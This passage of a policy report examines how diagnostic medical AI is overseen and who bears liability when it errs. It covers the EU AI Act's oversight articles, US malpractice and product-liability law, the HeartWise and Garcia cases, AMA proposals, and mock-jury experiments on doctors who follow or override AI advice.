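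Alan Smith, the head of Utah's medical licensing board, said the board learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt the pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions. The pilot has its own board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors. They may be good at finding faults in the software, but without a doctor they are poorly equipped to judge which faults would harm patients.

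Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell AP whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts believe the company is doing something the FDA regulates. The agency's January guidance supports their view, because it treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. It also treats analyzing any image for a medical purpose as a device function, which would include Nolla's face scans. The FDA can choose not to enforce its rules against some kinds of software, so the pilots may continue without a court settling the question.

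### The EU's AI Act

The EU already requires manufacturers to prove that medical devices are safe and perform as intended. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation known as a notified body has to check this evidence before sale. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such a check, or a safety component of one. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

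- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

These are abilities, and Article 14 does not explicitly require the overseer to use them for every patient. It is much stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's lawmakers did not set a similar requirement for reviewing each diagnosis.

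It is still unclear whether software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself would comply. A hospital could switch it off, and the doctor who requested the X-ray could ask for a radiologist's reading. But the power to override a particular report is of no use if nobody has a reason to look at the X-ray. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" probably leaves room for such systems if the hospital has other safeguards, such as rereading a sample.

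Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of deployers, which for diagnostic AI are usually hospitals and clinics. They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. These duties combine case-by-case review with system-level oversight, but they don't specify how much of each is required.

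The AI Act applies in addition to medical device law. A manufacturer can put the evidence for both into one technical file, and the notified body can check both in one assessment. The intended purpose in the device certificate still matters most for the doctor's role. If software is certified only as an aid, a hospital that lets it report results without a doctor would be breaching the instructions for use.

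The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses that includes triage of emergency patients. Some triage software may also be a medical device, so its maker would need to establish which date applies. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements and leaving device law to incorporate them. If that proposal becomes law, manufacturers may never have to meet Article 14 in its present form.

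### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software under device rules from 2002. These rules place many programs in the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers can certify their own products. The agency has said it intends to move more software into higher classes.

For X-rays and CT scans, radiation safety rules affect the human's role more. They require a recorded clinical evaluation of every exposure by someone the employer has authorised, so a person still has to sign reports that software like Oxipit's could issue by itself in the EU.

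In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, to advise it on a new framework. That winter, the commission asked for evidence on whether the current rules are adequate and how manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share responsibility. The MHRA planned to use the commission's recommendations for the framework in 2026. Until new rules take effect, the commission's work does not change what British hospitals must do.

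### Does the power to override lead to better decisions?

Letting doctors override an AI improves accuracy only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. No law described here requires hospitals to check whether this happens.

Article 14 and the FDA's guidance both mention automation bias, but neither mentions the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight, and clinicians in the Nairobi trial probably rejected a lot of correct advice. A hospital that trained its doctors only to distrust the software could lead them to reject even more good advice while still complying with the AI Act.

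In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies on public bodies' use of algorithms and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed software and lets institutions avoid responsibility for it. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

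Green wrote about government decisions such as bail and benefits, where the algorithm's accuracy is often doubtful. His first criticism applies more strongly to an AI that has outperformed doctors in good trials, because a less accurate overseer will find it harder to correct its mistakes. His second is weaker for such an AI, because oversight is not needed to excuse a bad product. Evidence that oversight works would also be easier to collect in medicine, where patients' later scans or biopsies often show whether the doctor or the AI was right.

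In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise lawmakers for adding a human without deciding what the human is for. They argue that combining a person with a machine creates a new system with its own ways of failing, so the law should regulate the combination. They also defend keeping people involved, because people can do more than correct errors. A person can take over when the software breaks down, explain a decision, treat the patient with respect, or slow the process down when haste would be dangerous. These benefits may justify a human role even if accuracy stays the same, but a hospital would then need to give the person a job other than checking answers.

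Defenders of the power to override can also point to the Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists used that power to dismiss many of the software's false alarms. A legal power to override also lets a clinician act on information about the patient that the software lacks, without first proving that the software is faulty.

The evidence favours keeping a human's power to override the AI, but not requiring doctors to review every case when that makes results worse. A better rule would require hospitals to state what the human should contribute and to test whether it happens. If a doctor checks diagnoses, the hospital would compare how the AI performs alone and with the doctor on the hospital's own patients. If someone has the power to stop the system, the hospital would check that this person receives the error rates and can find enough staff to take over.

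Such a rule would cost money, and small hospitals might need manufacturers or a shared service to do most of the testing. Lawmakers could sooner impose a simpler requirement that the human overseer have enough time to do the job. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention time. Some clinicians in the Boston study of AMIE said they had no chance to read the AI's material before the visit.

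## Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, or the software's manufacturer for selling a defective product. In the US, doctors and hospitals currently bear most of the liability, according to the legal scholar Sara Gerke in Medical Economics (2025). The EU is making claims against manufacturers easier from December 2026. Under either system, a patient may receive nothing if the software worked as expected and nobody was careless.

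### When is a doctor negligent?

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove four things:

- The doctor had a duty to care for the patient, which she normally has once she agrees to treat him.
- She breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in her place.
- The breach caused an injury.
- The injury is of a kind that the law compensates, such as disability, pain or lost earnings.

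Most disputes over a diagnosis concern whether the doctor breached her duty of care and whether that breach caused the harm. A wrong diagnosis is not automatically a breach, because competent doctors sometimes get diagnoses wrong. Each side calls other doctors as expert witnesses to explain what people in the field would have done. Courts therefore compare a doctor with her colleagues rather than with the most accurate method available, so she can be less accurate than diagnostic software without being negligent.

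*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) predicts how US courts would apply this test to a doctor who gets advice from an AI. Advice is standard if it matches what competent doctors would normally do, though it can still be wrong for a particular patient. The last column of the table below extends the paper's reasoning to a future in which competent doctors normally follow the AI.

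| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor | Result under current law | Result if following the AI is the standard of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Follows it | No injury | No injury |
| Standard | Yes | Rejects it | Liable | Liable |
| Standard | No | Follows it | Injury, but not liable | Injury, but not liable |
| Standard | No | Rejects it | No injury | No injury |
| Unusual | Yes | Follows it | No injury | No injury |
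| Unusual | Yes | Rejects it | Injury, but not liable | Liable |
| Unusual | No | Follows it | Liable | Injury, but not liable |
| Unusual | No | Rejects it | No injury | No injury |

Under current law, a doctor is liable only if she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed. This holds even if the AI is usually more accurate than she is. If the AI correctly recommends an unusual treatment and she gives standard care instead, she is not liable, even if the patient dies.

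The safest way for a doctor to use AI is therefore as a "confirmatory tool" for what she already planned to do, according to the analysis as reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Price and colleagues criticise this result, arguing in Radiology Business that the law encourages doctors to minimise AI's potential value. The loss is greatest when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, because it can improve her decisions only by recommending something she had not already planned to do.

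The table fits treatment better than diagnosis, because a guideline can specify the dose of a drug but not whether a particular mole is harmless. For a diagnosis, the standard of care mostly concerns how the doctor reached it, including what she examined and which tests she ordered. The table also describes legal rules, which jurors may not follow exactly. In experiments with mock juries, jurors have judged a doctor differently when an AI disagreed with her.

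### When following the AI becomes the standard

Only two results change in the last column. A doctor who rejects correct but unusual advice becomes liable, and one who follows incorrect unusual advice is no longer liable. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expect courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting its advice. Between the two changes, a doctor could avoid liability whether she followed unusual advice or rejected it.

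A doctor might also become liable for not using AI. In MDedge, the radiologist Saurabh Jha gave the example of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. If AI became part of the standard of care for finding these clots, a doctor who missed one without using it could be at legal risk. Jha did not think medicine had reached that stage.

Widespread use of AI does not by itself make diagnostic AI the standard of care. In an AMA survey (2026), 81% of US doctors used AI at work, but the most common uses were summarising research and writing notes. According to Medical Economics, Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the US and the EU. The surgeons did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected that to change.

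Courts can also raise the standard of care before the profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a pressure test for glaucoma. Doctors did not normally test patients under 40, but the judges reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless and could prevent blindness. A patient could make the same argument about accurate diagnostic software that costs a few cents to run. However, few courts have followed *Helling*. The software's good scores on written cases would also support the argument less strongly than a trial in real patients.

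### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

A patient who sues a manufacturer normally has to show a defect in the product's design or warnings. In many states, proving a design defect means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For diagnostic software, the alternative might be training on more data from similar patients or using a different threshold, such as the lower one that caught more cancers on Philips machines in the Swiss mammography study.

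A missed diagnosis isn't enough to prove a defect, because even good software misses some disease. The patient may need experts, the manufacturer's test results and enough data to show that the software performed worse than it should have. This evidence can cost more than an ordinary claim is worth.

The learned intermediary rule makes it harder for patients to win claims that a manufacturer failed to warn them. A manufacturer usually meets its duty under the rule by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. This makes sense if the doctor can use the warning to protect the patient. The rule has much less force when software gives its diagnosis directly to a patient, because no doctor receives the warning.

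US courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms. The judges treated the book's contents as ideas, but suggested that software might be different if it fails to do its job. An LLM's written answer has something in common with both the book and the software.

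Federal law can block the claim even if the software is defective. Congress barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones, and courts treat many lawsuits as such requirements. This is called preemption. Its effect depends on how the device reached the market:

| Route to market | Does federal law block claims about design and warnings? |
|---|---|
| Full premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices | Mostly yes, since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), unless the company broke a federal rule |
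| Clearance because the device is similar to an existing one | Mostly no, since *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) |
| De Novo authorisation, as for IDx-DR | Unsettled, but a federal trial court blocked such claims over a glucose monitor in 2024 |
| Exempt decision support software | No, because the FDA has set no requirements for it |

Stricter FDA review can therefore give manufacturers more protection from patients' lawsuits. For example, the agency moved some types of skin cancer device into a lower risk class, so new devices of those types will probably have less protection than their predecessors.

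### The Alabama heart-screening case

Contracts can also affect a manufacturer's liability. One example is the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), which people often oversimplify.

Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in August 2015 because his family wanted to know whether he had inherited the inborn heart defect that killed his father. The clinic's staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a company in Texas. Employees there entered them into the company's software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

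The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later from hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the company, the clinic and its two doctors, and a trial court dismissed the whole case before trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

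| Claim | HeartWise | Clinic | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Dismissed | Can continue | Can continue |
| Fraud, over HeartWise's advertising | Can continue | Dismissed | No such claim |

The judges gave several reasons why the developer, HeartWise, wasn't liable. Its licence limited its task to entering the data, running the software and returning the report. Alicia Sampson had not claimed that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or that its software was inaccurate, and she had no evidence of either. Nor had her complaint alleged that the company negligently designed the programme. Bettelheim's report on the AMA attributes the outcome to the licence, which he says left medical decisions to doctors.

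Her own cardiologist also blamed the clinic instead of HeartWise. He testified that the programme suited people in their fifties, so the clinic should not have used it for a man of 29.

Under the ruling, a developer can therefore still be liable for bad software even if a doctor makes the final decision. The judges accepted that HeartWise was responsible for having accurate protocols. Alicia Sampson's claim failed, but a patient with evidence that software had misclassified his results might succeed. The case is a limited guide to modern AI because HeartWise's software applied set protocols to measurements.

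The court let the fraud claim continue because there was evidence that Sampson had relied on HeartWise's website when he chose the clinic. One judge disagreed, pointing out that Sampson had written "Sister" on a form that asked how he had heard of the clinic. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false. Still, the case suggests a risk for companies that advertise software as better than doctors while describing it in their contracts as only an aid.

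The clinic and doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss the negligence claims against them, so those claims survived on procedural grounds. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that a doctor who relies on such a report is negligent.

A later case outside medicine may help patients. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims over a chatbot that she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the question. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts increasingly hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. No appeals court seems to have ruled yet on a diagnosis made by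 an LLM.

### What is the hospital liable for?

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. Many US doctors are independent contractors, so a hospital may deny responsibility for them. Courts can reject that defense if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital.

Hospitals also have their own duties. US courts have held them liable for failing to keep equipment safe, choose competent doctors or enforce adequate policies. For AI, these duties would probably include checking that the software suits the hospital's patients, training staff, and responding to signs of failure. The cardiologist in the Alabama case criticised the clinic on similar grounds, because he thought it had used the programme on the wrong patient.

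Audits can expose a hospital to claims. If its records show that software misses more cancers on a new scanner and the hospital does nothing, a harmed patient has strong evidence against it. A hospital that never audited the software would have no such records, but failing to audit may itself be negligent, especially if the manufacturer's instructions call for checks.

A hospital that requires doctors to use a particular tool has more control over the risk. The AMA has long argued that liability should reflect this, and *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an earlier AMA policy that called for liability and incentives to be clearly aligned where AI use is mandatory. If a hospital also disciplines doctors for overriding the software, it is harder to argue that the decision was really the doctor's.

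The party that a court orders to pay may not bear the final cost if it has a contract with an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover another's losses. A vendor could require a hospital to reimburse it for patients' claims, or a hospital with enough bargaining power could require the reverse. A small clinic might sign a standard licence and later discover that it has agreed to pay for the vendor's mistakes. The contract usually cannot take away a patient's right to sue, because the patient is not a party to it.

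### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products. Under both, the patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new directive makes several changes that matter for diagnostic AI:

- Software is explicitly a product, even when a hospital uses it over the internet. Free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
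- A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise after sale if they come from its updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
- If a patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
- A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
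- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence.

The directive defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It doesn't specify how many cancers an AI can miss before it counts as defective. A court could compare the software with competent doctors, rival software or the manufacturer's own claims, and the same software could pass one comparison and fail another.

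A 2015 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice may help patients in groups for whom the software performs badly. The court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a series with an abnormally high risk of failure, even without proof that the pacemaker itself was faulty. A patient might similarly argue that software was defective for everyone whose images came from a certain scanner.

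National law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. Some countries make it easier to claim against a hospital than the directive does against a manufacturer. In 2011 the Court of Justice considered the case of a French boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery. It allowed France to hold the public hospital liable without fault, provided the hospital could seek its money back from the manufacturer.

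The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence involving AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal matters less for case-by-case review, because the proposal did not cover harm from a human decision that only took an AI's advice into account.

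### One missed melanoma, three ways

An invented case shows how these rules combine. A 48-year-old man goes to a clinic with a mole on his calf. The clinic uses software that estimates the risk of melanoma from a photograph, and he goes home without a referral. A year later, a surgeon finds that the mole was a melanoma that has spread.

| What happened at the clinic | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in the EU |
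|---|---|---|
| The software gave a low risk and the doctor accepted it | The doctor's insurer or employer, if she was negligent; the manufacturer, if he proves a defect and federal law allows the claim | The doctor's insurer or the hospital, under national law; the manufacturer, if the software was defective |
| The software gave a high risk and the doctor overrode it | The doctor's insurer or employer, if she was negligent | The doctor's insurer or the hospital, under national law |
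| The software gave a low risk and no doctor looked | The manufacturer, if he proves a defect; the clinic, if it should not have used the software this way | The manufacturer, if the software was defective; the clinic, under national law |

**The AI is wrong and the doctor follows it.** If the patient's mole had doubled in size and started to bleed, a competent doctor would have referred him whatever the software indicated, so relying on it would be a poor defence. If the mole looked harmless, the doctor was probably not negligent, and the patient's best claim is against the manufacturer.

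The manufacturer may reply that its software finds 95% of melanomas, as advertised, and that the patient's was among the other 5%. His claim would be stronger if the company knew that its software did worse on skin like his and didn't disclose this. In the US, the company would probably have needed to warn only the doctor. In the EU, the patient could ask the court to order the company to disclose its test results. If the software was defective, any carelessness by the doctor would not reduce what the company owed the patient.

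If a doctor overrides an AI that correctly rated a patient's mole as high-risk, the patient has no product claim, because the software worked. The AI's result in his record is strong evidence against the doctor, but rejecting it was not necessarily negligent, because many flagged moles turn out to be harmless. A court would have to consider why she disagreed, whether she wrote down her reasons and whether she arranged to see him again.

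**No doctor looks at the mole.** The skin cancer devices that the FDA reclassified in March are for use by trained physicians. A US clinic that used one without a doctor would be going outside its authorised use, and the manufacturer would probably blame the clinic. If the FDA had authorised the software to work without a doctor, the manufacturer could not blame a doctor for missing the mistake, but the patient would still have to prove that the software was defective. The clinic might be liable for taking a blurred photograph or for failing to tell the patient to return if the mole changed.

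In every version, he also has to prove that the delay made a difference. Suppose that 90 of 100 such patients survive for ten years with immediate treatment, but only 60 do with treatment a year later. The delay then causes 30 of the 40 deaths after late treatment. If he dies within ten years, there is a 75% chance that immediate treatment would have saved him, which meets the usual test of "more likely than not". If the delay only reduced survival from 90 to 85, the chance would be 5 in 15, or 33%, and the claim could fail. Some US states would instead award a share of the damages for his lost chance of survival.

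### The AMA's proposal to protect doctors

In the AMA's survey, US doctors ranked clearer liability rules first among the regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI. The AMA published its own proposals in the autumn of 2026.

On 13 October the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for AI that performs clinical tasks. According to *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur), it would assign accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA released a more detailed framework on responsibility at the end of the month. In that second framework, the AMA divides responsibility between doctors, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnity clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should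 be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

The AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November. Bettelheim reports that the AMA now wants laws that protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation.

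The case for protecting doctors from liability is strongest when they could not have known about the error. Bettelheim describes triage software that misjudges the urgency of a case without the attending doctor knowing. Another example is a plausible AI recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. Making the doctor pay damages in such cases would not prevent further mistakes.

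But the doctor is sometimes best placed to prevent harm. In the melanoma case, she might see the mole bleeding while the software has only an old photograph. Under the AMA's own October principle, she should then be accountable. A broad liability shield could protect her whether she accepted a wrong answer from the software or rejected a right one, leaving her little financial reason to decide correctly. She would still have her professional duty, and might still risk losing her licence.

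State medical boards take a different view from the AMA. Their national federation issued guidance on AI for doctors and boards (FSMB (2024)) that, according to JD Supra, holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. This gives patients a clear person to blame, but it could make a doctor answer for errors she had no way to detect. A joint report on an accountability forum, released on 12 November, describes liability as unresolved (AMA and FSMB (2026)).

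The AMA's policies are also in tension with each other. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the AMA adopted a policy in June that AI tools should work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. It is hard to give doctors authority over the AI and also generally exempt them from liability for its errors. A narrower law could protect a doctor only when she had no reasonable opportunity to detect the error, and leave her liable for ignoring a clear warning sign.

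Compulsory insurance would help patients collect damages even if a small software company went bankrupt after one serious fault harmed hundreds of them. The main objection is cost, because insurers have few past claims from which to set a price and may charge new companies heavily or refuse to cover them. Small developers could meet the requirement more easily if the required coverage rose with the software's risk and number of users.

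### Should manufacturers pay for every miss?

When software works without a doctor, its manufacturer could accept liability for its diagnoses and insure against claims. Digital Diagnostics, the company behind IDx-DR, has said it does this. The AMA has supported this arrangement for autonomous AI since 2019, arguing that the developer is best placed to manage the risk.

Such a promise is most useful to patients if it covers ordinary misses as well as defects, but it would then hold software to a stricter standard than doctors. Suppose doctors miss 20 of 100 melanomas, 5 of them through negligence, and their insurers compensate those 5 patients. Software that replaces the doctors misses only 10. If its manufacturer has to compensate all 10 patients, it pays twice as many people as the insurers did, even though half as many melanomas were missed. The price of the software would rise, and some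 clinics might keep using less accurate doctors.

If the manufacturer pays only for proven defects, the opposite problem arises. Perhaps none of the 10 patients would receive anything, even though replacing the doctors saved the doctors' insurers from paying 5 claims. Both rules are defensible, but lawmakers should consider how their choice affects the speed at which hospitals adopt the software, as well as who gets compensation.

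Enterprise liability would instead make the hospital or health system responsible for all negligent care within it. In 1991, a study for the American Law Institute recommended a version of this for US hospitals. The patient would not have to work out whether the doctor, the nurse or the IT department made the mistake. The hospital could also reduce the risk by choosing better software, giving staff more time or negotiating with the vendor.

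Shifting liability from doctors to the enterprise works best in large organisations. A doctor who runs a small practice is the enterprise, so the change would not help her. Hospitals also cannot repair a manufacturer's model, so they would need a right to recover money from the manufacturer for defects. Without that right, manufacturers would have less reason to fix the defects.

No-fault funds compensate injured patients without first deciding who was to blame. New Zealand's public scheme compensates injuries from treatment and largely bars patients from suing over them. Sweden's patient insurance pays for avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence. A fund for diagnostic AI could collect a levy each time a clinic used the software.

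Suppose clinics use melanoma software a million times a year, 10,000 of the moles are melanomas, and the software misses 5% of those, or 500. If the delay seriously harmed 100 of those patients and the fund paid them an average of $200,000 each, it would need $20 million a year, or $20 per use, before administrative costs.

A compensation fund would still have to separate the harm caused by a missed diagnosis from the harm the disease would have done anyway. Under a flat levy, manufacturers of accurate and inaccurate software would pay the same amount, so they would have no reason to improve. Charging each manufacturer according to its software's record would solve that, but the fund would need reliable figures on missed diagnoses, which few hospitals can supply.

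## Do people blame the doctor for disagreeing with an AI, and is that fair?

In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor was negligent, and jurors do not always apply the law as legal scholars expect. In experiments, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a disease if an AI had found it. Some of that extra blame is fair, because the AI's warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors seem to overestimate how often such warnings are right, and people also hold doctors responsible for AI errors that doctors had little chance of noticing.

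### What the mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, led the main experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors heard about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

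| What jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 78.7% sided with the patient in the lung cancer case when the AI had found the cancer. This was again a higher share than when the AI had missed it.

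A radiologist who missed the bleed therefore fared about 17 percentage points worse if an AI had found it than if no AI had been used. If the AI also missed the bleed, the radiologist fared only about 6 points better than with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic until they learn that it makes mistakes. When the AI had also missed the bleed, jurors may also have reasoned that if its all-clears are rarely wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see. According to Bettelheim, knowing the error rate also made jurors less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. In that situation, the useful figure is the share of the AI's warnings that are false alarms.

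Bernstein's team then tested whether the way a radiologist works affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that this second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, had 282 participants and reused a case from the earlier research. About 75% of participants found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

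Reading a scan twice, once before and once after seeing the AI's opinion, may do more to protect the radiologist from liability than to help the patient. In the experiments by Everett and Agarwal, doctors did no better when they formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. A second reading also takes time, and Bernstein discussed this trade-off between time and liability with AJMC (2026). Hospitals often buy the software to save radiologists' time, so they may not want them to read scans twice.

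### Following or rejecting advice on treatment

Earlier experiments concerned treatment. Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted that courts would mostly ask whether a doctor gave standard care, whatever the AI advised. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this prediction on US adults with a case adapted from Price, Gerke and Cohen's paper. A hospital's AI recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the usual 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. Her doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

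Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, and do not use juries in these cases. The table rearranges the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received:

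| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

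US adults judged the same treatment less reasonable when the AI had advised against it. In 2020 the difference was 1.22 points for both usual and unusual doses. In 2023 it was 0.42 points, which was still statistically significant. The public may have become less impressed by AI, but the difference may also have shrunk because the two studies recruited people through different companies. The German results were less consistent. Doctors judged treatment less reasonable for going against the AI's advice only when the dose was unusual, while other adults did so only when it was usual.

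Standard care therefore protected doctors less than Price and colleagues predicted. In 2020, US adults even gave a higher rating to a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice than to one who gave the usual dose against that advice. In 2023, they rated these two doctors about the same.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following AI. That conclusion applies to doctors whose hospital already uses the tool. Neither study tested a version without AI, so they can't show whether a doctor would be legally safer if the hospital had never bought the tool.

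### What mock juries cannot show

Participants in these experiments read a short account and answered alone. In a real trial, each side calls experts, lawyers question them, and the jurors discuss the case before reaching a verdict. A defence expert could explain that the software flags many healthy patients, which might lead jurors to blame the doctor less for disagreeing with it. They might blame the doctor more if the patient's expert told them that the software usually outperforms radiologists.

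Tobia and colleagues note that many more malpractice claims settle than reach a jury. Jurors' attitudes still matter, because both sides consider the likely verdict when they negotiate. But attitudes to AI are changing quickly, and Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents to check the experiments against.

Every case in these studies also began with an injured patient who had sued, so the 72.9% is not the chance that a doctor who overrides an AI will lose a lawsuit. Most overrides never lead to a claim, because the doctor was right or the mistake did little harm.

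### The safer course for the doctor

If jurors punish doctors for dismissing correct warnings, a doctor can protect herself by following every warning or ordering more tests. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges from an ultrasound that a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI rates it highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's rating, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

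Ordering tests mainly to avoid a lawsuit is called defensive medicine. Under the rule given earlier, a scan is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is its benefit to a sick patient and *H* its harm to a healthy one. If missing the disease also harms the doctor by *L*, through a lawsuit or damage to her reputation, she will order a scan when the probability exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H* + *L*). If *B* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 10% without *L* and 5% when *L* is ten times *H*. At the lower threshold, a patient with a 7% chance of disease gets a scan whose expected harm to the patient outweighs its expected benefit.

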